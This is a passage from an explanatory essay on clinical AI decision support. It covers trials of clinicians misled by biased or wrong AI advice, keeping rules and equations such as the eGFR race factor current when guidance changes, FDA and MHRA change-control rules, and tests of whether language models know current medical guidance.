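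Each clinician was to diagnose two patients without AI and six with it. For three of those six, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three they came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the X-ray regions each prediction was based on.

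| What the clinician saw | Change in accuracy | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 73.0% |
| Standard model | +2.9 points | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points | 77.4% |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points | 63.9% |

With the biased models, heat maps improved accuracy by about 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit. But even a gain of 7.2 points would make up for less than two-thirds of the average accuracy lost with the biased models.

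The heat maps did contain a clue to the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To use that clue, a doctor had to notice that the map highlighted bone, work out that bone density was a proxy for age, and decide how far to discount the prediction. A line on the screen such as "Age 80 or over: +30 points" would have made the bias much plainer, but the trial didn't test one.

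### Reasoning written by language models

Written reasoning is easier to follow than a heat map, and one recent trial found that it helped radiologists. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with GPT-4, which gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy with step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 percentage points higher than without AI and 7.2 points higher than with a plain diagnosis.

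Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25.0% to 30.6% of the time with a plain diagnosis. With the list, they followed a wrong first choice 63.3% to 80.0% of the time. Radiologists were more accurate with the reasoning than with a plain diagnosis partly because the model was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it did not. They also followed its correct diagnoses somewhat more often.

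When the diagnosis was right but the step-by-step reasoning contained an error, radiologists followed the advice 94.0% of the time. This was good for those patients, but Liu and colleagues would still count such a case as an error, and an auditor could not have detected it from the radiologists' answers.

The list may also have caused omissions. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so a radiologist stops thinking of others.

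*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment on natural-language explanations. The explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be chance.

Written explanations did more harm in Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. In one of their two experiments, 623 members of the public looked at photographs and tried to tell melanoma from harmless moles. An image classifier supplied the prediction, and a language model wrote reasons for it whether it was right or wrong. When the classifier mistook one mole for melanoma, the language model wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". The table shows how the AI's advice changed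 people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations still gave the largest average gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the basic display, because the AI was right about 10 of every 12 images. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, written explanations would be worse than the basic display once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. Average accuracy alone would not have revealed this risk.

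In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians had to name the skin disease in a photograph. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that the physicians were resilient to incorrect explanations and that written explanations improved their accuracy the least. This resilience may be partly due to the difficulty of the task. Without AI, the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could change.

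Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that developers and users should stop asking models to give users reasons for their outputs. They think such text makes the model look like an expert whose judgement can replace the reader's own. The results from the public support this view, but the radiologists' results don't, since those who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. It therefore seems premature either to ban written reasoning for clinicians or to claim that it works as a safeguard.

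General training about AI may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. They could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, and about 70% did. Those who received answers with deliberate errors did significantly worse. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the harm.

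### Cited guideline text

A clinician can check a citation by reading it, which should make citations more useful than a model's account of its own reasoning. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology and a retrieval system called CORA. Each physician answered 16 questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with passages from guidelines or a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could change their own.

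Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. What they did when they disagreed with CORA depended heavily on how they had rated the passages:

| Situation | Desired response | At least one passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Adopt CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
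| Physician right, CORA wrong | Keep own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who doubted the passages resisted nearly all the wrong answers but also failed to adopt two-thirds of the right ones. When a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians usually gave up their own correct answer. Chanda and colleagues suspect that many such passages covered the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence needed to answer the question.

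The most worrying figure comes from only 23 decisions. The researchers did not control which passages seemed supportive, so the questions behind those decisions may have been harder. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it can't show whether the citations caused the improvement or the harm.

The physicians had little chance to notice superseded guidance, because the researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks. Software that follows the FDA's guidance would show the source and its date, which might help users notice when guidance has been superseded. But the physicians in this study had to rate every passage before they could continue, whereas ordinary users can ignore citations. Lack and colleagues cite research on Google's AI summaries in which fewer than 1% of searchers clicked a link to check the source.

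### Heat maps, input weights and stated uncertainty

Other experiments suggest that heat maps add little to the AI's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw heat maps. The last increase was not significant.

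Studies of dermatologists disagree about whether explanations improve diagnostic accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that AI advice raised balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3% and that explanations added no significant further gain. A follow-up with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), found a significant gain from explanations. Neither result shows whether the dermatologists rejected more wrong advice, because both combine cases where the AI was right and wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, so its positive result can't show this either.

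There is less evidence about explanations that show which inputs mattered most. Lack and colleagues describe a study in which many participants didn't notice that two explanations prioritized opposite features. When an explanation contradicted known medical facts, some participants said "the model must know something I don't".

Ghassemi's proposal to tell doctors when a model is likely to be wrong also needs a direct test. Even the simplest display in the dermatology experiments included a confidence score. No group saw the prediction alone, so the effect of the score is unknown.

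How hard an explanation is to check may matter more than its format. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify independently. By that reasoning, a display that sets each criterion beside the patient's values, as in the apixaban example, should work better than a heat map because a doctor could check it in seconds, though none of these experiments tested such a display.

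### Experience, time and the order of advice

The mammogram study shows that experience offers some protection against wrong advice, but even very experienced radiologists lost much of their accuracy. Smaller differences in experience may not matter much. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found no significant difference in accuracy between student and qualified radiographers, though it grouped newly qualified radiographers with long-serving ones. Experience also doesn't clearly determine who benefits from explanations. In the follow-up study of dermatologists, it didn't correlate with how much they gained.

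More time may not help clinicians catch errors, although the FDA assumes it does when it denies its exemption to time-critical software. Spitzer and colleagues set no time limit, and radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning still followed about three in ten wrong diagnoses. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI repeated pathologists' own mistaken estimates of how much of a sample was tumour. The agreement reinforced their mistakes, and time pressure weakened this effect.

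Asking clinicians to decide before they see the advice looks more promising. In the dermatology experiments, wrong advice hurt both groups more when they saw it before deciding. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred especially strongly to a language model when they saw its explanation before forming their own view. But late advice may also correct fewer mistakes. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy and late ones had little effect. As the pathology experiment shows, an independent first judgement gives no protection when the AI makes the same mistake as the clinician.

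Nearly all these studies used written cases or stored images. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and those of doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors weren't just copying the chatbot's assessments, but the trial doesn't show how they would have responded to wrong advice.

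### What people say they want

Surveys give a different impression. Mihut, Pantea and colleagues surveyed 287 people in Romania for *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry* (2026). About half were dental professionals, a quarter were lawyers, and the rest were forensic physicians, healthcare administrators and patient representatives. 87.8% said they would not trust an AI recommendation if they couldn't verify its reasoning, and 84.3% rated the importance of clear explanations at least eight out of ten.

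The sample was not random, and two-thirds of respondents came from the Bucharest area. Fewer than half were familiar with AI-based healthcare devices, so many were predicting how they would react to tools they didn't know. Such predictions can fail because people who sincerely refuse to trust reasoning they can't verify can still be misled by reasoning they believe they have verified. The physicians who used CORA checked the sources but gave up 15 correct answers because a passage seemed to support a wrong one.

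The respondents may have good reasons to want explanations even if explanations don't help them catch errors. When an AI-assisted diagnosis is wrong, 77.4% would hold the clinician responsible, and a person who will be blamed may reasonably want to know the basis for the advice. They didn't see explanations as a replacement for testing, since 91.3% wanted systems tested on diverse groups of patients before authorities approve them.

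### What developers and auditors can do with the same information

Defenders of readable logic can reply that these trials should have tested developers and auditors instead of clinicians. Ghassemi, who doubts that explanations help a doctor with a single patient, still supports using them in audits. A developer or auditor who finds a fault once can protect every later patient. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* distinguishes engineers, who use knowledge of a model's inner workings for debugging, from clinicians, who care more about whether its outputs make clinical sense.

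The same article describes a model by Deasy and colleagues that predicts deaths in intensive care. The developers trained it on many variables without first selecting the relevant ones. Closer inspection showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. The prediction would become unreliable if the pattern of visits changed, for instance at a hospital where priests visit every patient. A doctor who saw only a high risk score would have had no reason to suspect that the model relied on priest visits, but an auditor with a ranked list of predictors could spot this at once.

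This case, like the asthma term and the COVID-19 detectors, shows that inspection can find serious faults, but not how often it does. Researchers are more likely to publish an inspection that found something strange than one that missed a fault, and they rarely report the hours spent on false leads. Auditors could also have found the age bias in Jabbour and colleagues' model without any explanation, by comparing its predictions for similar patients just under and just over 80.

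Auditors may also be falsely reassured, like the people shown a model's weights in the experiment Ghassemi cited. Those people were not auditors with time and test data, so the result may not apply to auditors. A trial like Jabbour's could test this. Researchers would give audit teams several models, some with planted faults, and show the weights or explanations to a random half of the teams. They would then count the faults each team found, the false alarms it raised and the hours it spent.

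## Re-checking rules, equations and trained predictors when guidance changes

Planted faults would test how well auditors find mistakes present in a model from the start. A sound system can also become outdated when guidance changes. A hospital can then edit a single rule or recompute an equation. A trained predictor is harder to correct because it learned the old practice from thousands of patients' records.

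### How fast guidance ages

Shekelle and colleagues, in *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001), checked 17 guidelines from the US federal agency. They searched for newer publications and asked members of the original expert panels about new evidence (AHRQ, 2002). Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, and three were still valid. The researchers reached no conclusion about the last. They estimated that one in ten such guidelines is out of date after 3.6 years and half are after 5.8 years.

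A guideline may contain dozens of recommendations, but a decision support rule often depends on only one. Spanish researchers followed 113 individual recommendations on depression, prostate cancer, stroke and childhood obesity. They counted a recommendation as outdated once a published study could justify changing it. By that definition, 92% were still valid after one year, 81% after three years and 78% after four.

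At those rates, a hospital with 200 rules, each based on one up-to-date recommendation, would have about 16 to reconsider after a year and 37 after three. Far fewer would need to give different advice. Of the 25 recommendations that the Spanish researchers classed as needing an update, only one changed direction. New studies more often changed the quality of the evidence behind a recommendation. The check took 43 people 1,171 hours, and few hospitals could spare the staff time to repeat it.

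Both studies measured when new evidence appeared, but guidance is superseded only when its issuer changes it. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) used dates closer to what a hospital needs. It recorded when NICE published each of its COVID-19 recommendations, when it decided to update them, and when the new versions appeared. NICE monitored these "living" guidelines continuously and changed them whenever something prompted it to.

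Living guidelines make a fixed review date less useful. Even with ordinary guidelines, a hospital that reviewed its diabetes rules every January would have missed NICE's February 2026 change for 11 months. *Continuous surveillance of a pregnancy clinical guideline* reports that 14 of 35 handbooks for guideline developers recommend an update within two to three years, but that developers find such deadlines hard to meet. A hospital therefore needs both a regular review date and someone to watch for announcements.

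### Rules that carry their own history

When NICE announces a change in guidance, the hospital has to find the rules it affects. In the 1970s, TEIRESIAS stored an author, a date and a reason with each new rule. Arden Syntax, a format for medical rules that became a standard in 1992, gives every rule fixed places for this kind of information.

A rule in Arden Syntax is a text file called a medical logic module, which usually covers a single decision. The maintenance section names the author, the specialist responsible for the medical content, the version and the date of the last change. The library section explains the rule's purpose and lists its sources. The knowledge section contains the event that triggers the rule, the data it reads, its conditions and its action.

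Newer formats have fields for more dates. FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health data, includes a format called PlanDefinition for guidelines that a computer can apply. The table shows how a hospital might fill in both formats for a fictional diabetes rule.

| Information | Arden Syntax | FHIR PlanDefinition | Fictional entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible people | Author, specialist | Author, reviewer | Dr A. Shah, diabetes team |
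| Version | Version | Version | 3.0 |
| Last change | Date | Date | 2 March 2026 |
| Source | Citations | Related artifact | NICE, *Type 2 diabetes in adults*, February 2026, section on first treatment |
| Status | Testing, research, production or expired | Draft, active, retired or unknown | In use |
| Last review | No separate field | Last review date | 2 March 2026 |
| Intended period of use | No separate field | Effective period | From 9 March 2026 |

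If the hospital had kept entries like these for the previous version, it could have listed, on the day of NICE's announcement, every rule based on the old guideline. The source entry should identify the section or recommendation, because the guideline covers many decisions, most of which may not have changed.

Even with these entries, somebody has to compare a rule's source with the issuer's latest version to keep the rule current. A rule that is overdue for this check will keep running unless the hospital's software flags or stops it. Switching off every overdue rule would be dangerous, since a warning about warfarin could disappear overnight. It seems safer to notify the rule's owner first and stop the rule only if the new guidance makes it harmful.

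With Arden Syntax, each hospital must also write its own instructions, inside curly braces, for fetching items such as a patient's current drugs, because hospitals store their data under different codes. If those codes later change, the rule can stop working even though its medical content is still correct.

### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

In 2016 Adam Wright and colleagues described a failure of this kind at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. An alert reminded doctors to order thyroid tests for patients on long-term amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. In 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert's rule, which still looked for 40. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so the alert appeared less and less often instead of stopping at once. The fault was discovered by chance years later, when the alert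 failed to appear during a demonstration.

The researchers described three other malfunctions at the hospital. An accidental edit stopped an alert about lead tests for children. A software upgrade produced large numbers of false alerts. An error in an outside company's drug classification led the system to recommend drugs such as aspirin to patients who were already taking one. In a small survey, 93% of the chief medical information officers who replied had seen at least one malfunction where they worked. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis, quotes the researchers' conclusion that hospitals' existing checks were inadequate to catch such faults before they reached users.

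*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases from various organisations. Some alerts appeared when they shouldn't have, and others failed to appear. A common cause was a faulty list of the ways a patient can take a drug. For example, a rule meant for drugs that circulate through the whole body might also include eye drops.

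*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists changed clinical recommendations among the causes of alert malfunctions, along with new workflows, software releases and hospital policies. If doctors keep dismissing an outdated alert, an auditor can review their overrides, but an alert that never appears produces no overrides to review.

Reading the amiodarone rule would not necessarily have exposed the fault. The condition was medically correct, and an auditor would have noticed the mismatch only by looking up the code in the current drug list. Three other checks would have worked without anyone reading the rule. The hospital could have run a fictional patient on amiodarone through the system every night and raised an alarm if no alert appeared, provided that staff re-entered the drug after each update to the list. It could have plotted the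 number of alerts per week, although a slow decline is easy to miss. It could also have searched its records separately for patients on amiodarone with no recent thyroid test, then checked whether their doctors had seen the alert.

### The race factor in kidney function estimates

Even a public equation can take decades to correct. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which is how much fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Measuring GFR directly is slow, so laboratories usually estimate it (eGFR) from creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle and builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.

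The influential MDRD equation of 1999 raised the GFR estimate for Black patients by 18%, because Black study participants had a higher measured GFR than white participants with the same age, sex and creatinine. Its developers suggested that greater average muscle mass explained the difference. The CKD-EPI equation of 2009 kept the adjustment but reduced it to 15.9%.

Anyone could see this number, so both sides knew what the equation did and disagreed about whether to keep the race factor. Critics objected that race is a social category and a poor substitute for muscle mass, and that the equation gave no sensible answer for a patient with one Black parent. They also argued that a higher estimate could delay a Black patient's referral to a specialist or placement on the transplant list. Defenders replied that removing the factor would make estimates for Black patients less accurate. An estimate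 that is too low can lead a doctor to withhold a useful drug or give too small a dose.

Some American hospitals dropped the factor on their own from 2017. In September 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new CKD-EPI equation, which researchers had refitted without race. For men with creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL, the two versions are:

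2009: eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

2021: eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

The units are millilitres per minute for a standard body size. For a man of 60 with creatinine of 3.5 mg/dL, the calculation goes as follows:

| | 2009, Black patient | 2009, other patient | 2021, any patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 141 | 141 | 142 |
| Creatinine term | 0.1936 | 0.1936 | 0.1960 |
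| Age term | 0.6561 | 0.6561 | 0.6886 |
| Race factor | 1.159 | 1 | None |
| eGFR | 20.8 | 17.9 | 19.2 |

In the United States, an adult on the kidney transplant list starts to build up waiting time once their GFR is 20 or lower, or from the start of regular dialysis if that is earlier. The Black patient in the table did not yet qualify under the 2009 equation, because his creatinine would have had to reach about 3.6. Under the 2021 equation, he qualifies at about 3.4.

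The new equation moves some other patients in the opposite direction. A 60-year-old man who is not Black and has a creatinine of 3.3 scores 19.2 on the 2009 equation and 20.6 on the 2021 one, so he would now have to wait longer to qualify.

The new equation was not more accurate for everyone either. In a validation on 4,050 people, the 2009 version overestimated GFR by a median of 3.7 in Black participants and 0.5 in others. The 2021 version underestimated it by 3.6 in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. Deleting the race factor from the 2009 equation without refitting it would have underestimated GFR by 7.1 in Black participants. The validation measured these errors, but people still had to decide which were more acceptable.

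Because the coefficients were public, hospitals could also correct past decisions. The national transplant network barred race-based estimates of kidney function in July 2022, and from January 2023 it required transplant programmes to identify Black candidates whose waiting time should have started earlier. By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 candidates had gained an average of about two years of waiting time. Each correction required both the formula and an old, dated creatinine result, so the formula alone would have been of little use to a patient whose records were missing.

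When an equation is revised, a rule that uses its output can give different advice even if nobody edits the rule. US labelling contraindicates metformin when the eGFR is below 30. For a 60-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 2.5, the revised equation lowers the estimate from 31.2 to 28.7, so a rule that enforces this limit would now block the drug. Any predictor trained on the old estimates would also receive numbers with a slightly different meaning.

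Countries didn't all make the same correction. NICE dropped the ethnicity adjustment in August 2021, but British laboratories largely kept the rest of the 2009 equation, which gives the man in the table 17.9 instead of 19.2. Logs should therefore name the equation, because an auditor who sees only "eGFR" can't tell which one produced the value.

### Old records reward old care

A trained predictor has no single coefficient that represents superseded guidance. It learns from past cases and their labels, which are the answers the developer wants it to reproduce, and a change in practice can alter both the cases and the labels.

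Suppose a company trains a system to recommend diabetes treatments, using doctors' prescriptions as the labels. Its records start in January 2017, and for most of the period since then doctors usually prescribed metformin alone. The company retrains the system on all its records through November 2026. Even if every doctor had followed NICE's new advice from the day it was announced, only about 8% of the new patients in those records would have been treated under it. The system would probably keep recommending metformin alone, and a test on a random sample of the same records would give it a good score for doing so.

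Using only recent records would help, but doctors adopt new guidance slowly, so many recent labels would still reflect the old advice. For a system that recommends treatment, the company can do better by relabeling each old patient's record with the current recommendation, worked out by clinicians or by a program that applies the new guideline.

Relabelling old records doesn't work for a system that predicts what will happen to patients. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 of 1,000 patients on metformin alone will go into hospital with heart failure within five years. If new guidance adds a second drug that prevents three in ten of these admissions, only 70 of 1,000 similar patients will be admitted. The model may still rank the patients correctly, and so keep the same AUC, but its predicted risks will be too high. Nobody knows which of the original patients the second drug would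 have kept out of hospital, so the company needs outcomes from patients who have received the new treatment. In this example, the full five-year results would not arrive until 2031.

Guidance can also change who counts as a patient. In 2017 American cardiologists lowered the usual threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80, which gave millions more people the diagnosis. A model trained before then on "patients with high blood pressure" had few people with these milder readings in its training data.

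The asthma effect in the pneumonia model was vulnerable to the same kind of change. London defended the model on the grounds that it predicted deaths correctly under the usual care. Even that defence would have failed if a new guideline had led hospitals to stop sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care. An auditor who had read the model's asthma term would have known to check the predictions for those patients first.

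### A procedure for re-checking a system

The steps below combine these lessons into one procedure, which starts when a guideline's issuer announces a change.

| Step | What the auditor does | Does it work without readable logic? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the change | Write down the old advice, the new advice, the patients affected and the date | Yes |
| 2. Find what depends on it | Search for affected inputs, labels, thresholds and sources | Partly, if the documentation lists them |
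| 3. Rerun old cases | Compare the system's answers with the new guidance | Yes, if the auditor can submit cases |
| 4. Examine disagreements | Sort them by cause and possible harm | Mostly, though causes are harder to find |
| 5. Correct the system | Edit, retrain, restrict or withdraw it, then repeat steps 3 and 4 | Editing the logic needs it, but the other options don't |
| 6. Find past patients | Search the log for people who may need different care | Yes, if the records are good enough |

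For the diabetes rule, step 2 takes minutes because the drug names and the source are in the file. For a trained predictor, the hospital depends on the developer to disclose which inputs the model uses, how the developer defined the labels, and the dates of the training data. The hospital does not need access to the model's weights to learn any of this.

Step 3 needs a varied set of cases because a random sample may contain few patients near a threshold, where a small change has the most effect. For the kidney equation, an auditor can calculate who is affected. Among 60-year-old Black men, only those with creatinine between about 3.4 and 3.6 fall on different sides of the transplant threshold. With an opaque predictor, the auditor has to find such boundaries by submitting the same patient's data many times with slightly different values. That is feasible for one or two inputs but not for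 every combination of 46.

Old cases can also lack information that the new guidance requires. The kidney task force recommended wider use of cystatin C, a blood test that depends less on muscle than creatinine does. Most old records don't include a cystatin C result, so rerunning them would show little about how a system handles one. The auditor has to add new or invented cases that include it.

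A single agreement score isn't enough for step 4. Suppose the hospital edits its diabetes system and reruns 400 old cases. Clinicians have decided that the new guidance changes the right answer in 300 of them, always to the new drug combination.

| | System's answer changed | System's answer stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance changed the right answer | 285 | 15 |
| Guidance did not change the right answer | 8 | 92 |

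If the old answers were right under the old guidance, the system now agrees with the new guidance in 377 cases, or 94%. The other 23 contain two faults. In the 15 cases, the system still gives the old advice, perhaps because a second rule overrides the edited one. The eight cases are more dangerous if they include patients with a previous episode of ketoacidosis, because the system would now recommend a drug that could harm them. An auditor can find both groups without reading the logic, but would need the rules or a log of which ones fired to discover that a second rule caused the 15 failures.

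Some disagreements may be errors in the clinicians' answers, so someone should check both their answers and the system's before changing the system. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports on a February 2026 meeting about changes to AI devices. Experts there agreed that test datasets probably have to change along with the product, but this also changes the standard for comparing its versions. An auditor can keep the comparison fair by testing both versions against both the old and new answers.

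The choice in step 5 depends on the kind of system. A hospital can edit its own rule or replace an equation within a day. If a predictor ranks patients correctly but overestimates their risks, the developer may only need to recalibrate it by adjusting its scores to match recent outcomes. If the model learned to recommend superseded care, the developer has to change the labels and retrain it. While they wait, hospitals can add a fixed rule to block the outdated recommendation, or stop using the model for the affected patients. Withdrawal is the only option always available to a hospital, although it may be difficult for a service that depends on the tool.

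### Who has to approve the change

A hospital that writes its own rules can usually approve changes to them itself. Developers don't need the FDA's permission to update software that qualifies for the American exemption. If an update to a regulated device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, the developer generally has to make a new submission to the FDA, and outdated advice could remain in use while the developer prepares it.

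American law allows the FDA to approve some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what to include, and a revised version from August 2025 recommends the same three parts:

1. A description of the planned modifications, including whether they will be automatic and whether they will apply everywhere or vary by site.
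2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing each modification, with pass marks that the developer sets in advance.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, and of how the protocol controls the risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the developer can make those modifications without another submission. A modification that misses its pass mark falls outside the plan. Releasing a significant change without following the plan generally makes the device illegal to sell. The FDA also recommends that developers tell users that the device has a plan and how they will learn about updates, for example through a version history. Hospitals can repeat the re-check procedure when they learn of an update.

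Such a plan suits gradual changes in practice. The maker of the heart failure model could plan to retrain it every year on recent patients and release the new version only if its predicted risks matched outcomes at hospitals that supplied no training data. The FDA's examples of suitable modifications include this kind of retraining, support for new equipment that supplies the same type of input, and some new uses within the original patient population.

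A sudden change in guidance is harder to plan for. The FDA recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific modifications that the developer can test, and nobody in 2024 could have specified what NICE would recommend in 2026. A general promise to follow future guidelines would probably be too vague. A developer might have more success with a narrower plan. For example, it could replace the kidney equation if a named professional body recommends a new one, then rerun a fixed set of cases with limits on how many decisions may change. Even then, the device has to keep its intended use, so a model that predicts heart failure could not start recommending diabetes drugs under the plan.

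Britain has no formal system of this kind yet. The MHRA supports change control plans, but current device regulations don't provide for them. In September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare concluded that AI models need timely updates to remain safe and effective, and that the current rules don't make this easy, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

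Experts at the February workshop tested a draft MHRA flowchart for deciding which changes are significant enough to need a new assessment. Its steps cover the device's intended purpose, then the change to the product, then the likely impact. The experts thought the size of a technical change was a poor guide to its importance. Changing one number in a rule may alter the treatment of thousands of patients, as with the kidney equation.

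They also worried about the combined effect of small updates, none of which would need a new assessment by itself. They wanted developers to track this effect and define when to return to an earlier version. If guidance has changed, however, the earlier version may contain superseded advice. The hospital would then have to choose between a faulty new version and an outdated old one, unless it could do without the software for a while.

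Eye2Gene, one of the products discussed, analyses scans of the retina to help identify inherited eye diseases. It resembles a guideline-based system because the knowledge behind it keeps growing as researchers discover more genes that cause these diseases. The experts could not settle whether adding a gene would change the product's intended use or could be part of a plan. They asked the MHRA for guidance on managing such systems.

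The MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (6 October 2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations and that the MHRA committed to publishing draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026. As of 5 December, the draft does not appear to have come out. Until the MHRA issues final guidance, British manufacturers must decide themselves, or with the organisation that certifies their device, whether an update prompted by new medical advice needs a fresh assessment.

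## Whether language models follow current guidance

A hospital can correct its own diabetes rule by editing one file, but a language model has no separate diabetes rule to edit. Training adjusts billions of weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, which includes old guidelines, new guidelines, and articles and websites that repeat one or the other. What the model learns about the diabetes drug metformin is spread across weights that also affect its answers on other subjects, so nobody can correct outdated advice by finding and deleting a sentence.

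Old advice may also be more common in the training text. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) counted how often the titles of thousands of medical reviews appeared in the public training text of the model OLMo 2. The average count fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest, probably because older reviews have had longer to spread across the web.

A language model can therefore give outdated advice for at least three reasons:

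- Its developers collected the training text before the guidance changed.
- The training text included the change, but the model still answers from the older text.
- The software supplied the new guidance with the question, and the model ignored or misapplied it.

### Questions whose answers changed

Vladika and colleagues built a test called MedChangeQA from the reviews of Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies and updates many of its reviews. They collected review abstracts published between 2000 and January 2024. They then used GPT-4o mini to turn each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and for 512 of them the verdict had changed. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence on whether long-term antibiotics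 prevent repeat urinary infections in children, but a 2019 review concluded that they may. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked all 512 questions.

Eight models answered the 512 questions from memory and gave the outdated verdict between 32% and 41% of the time. Picking one of the three verdicts at random would give the outdated one about 33% of the time. The models' scores against the current verdicts were also close to chance. MedChangeQA therefore shows that these models didn't know the current verdicts, but it is weak evidence that they remembered the old ones. All eight came out between 2023 and January 2025, and newer models may do better.

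Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, provide clearer evidence. They used language models to link successive versions of the same guideline, find recommendations that had changed, and write 721 multiple-choice questions about them. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other plausible answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1%, and either of the other two 2.9%. If GPT-5 had simply been guessing when it didn't know, it would have chosen the other two answers more often than the outdated one. (The outdated answer may also have been the most convincing of the three, which would exaggerate the difference.)

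The models' accuracy declined gradually as guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the date when each model's training text ends. Missing text therefore explains only part of the decline. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in the training text.

When models were asked whether a recommendation was current in each year from 2000 to 2026, GPT-5 switched its answers at the right year for only 3.6% of the guidelines tested. An auditor investigating a decision from 2019 therefore needs a dated copy of the guideline, because a model's answer about what the guideline recommended that year is unreliable.

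Newer models know more of the recent changes in medical advice. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) reports accuracy on recently reversed advice of 76% for GPT-4o and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. Answering from memory, GPT-5.5 got at least 92% of the questions it was given right. Timing may explain part of this improvement, since a reversal that was too recent for GPT-4o's training text could be well covered in GPT-5.5's. No model can know from memory about a guideline published after its training text ends.

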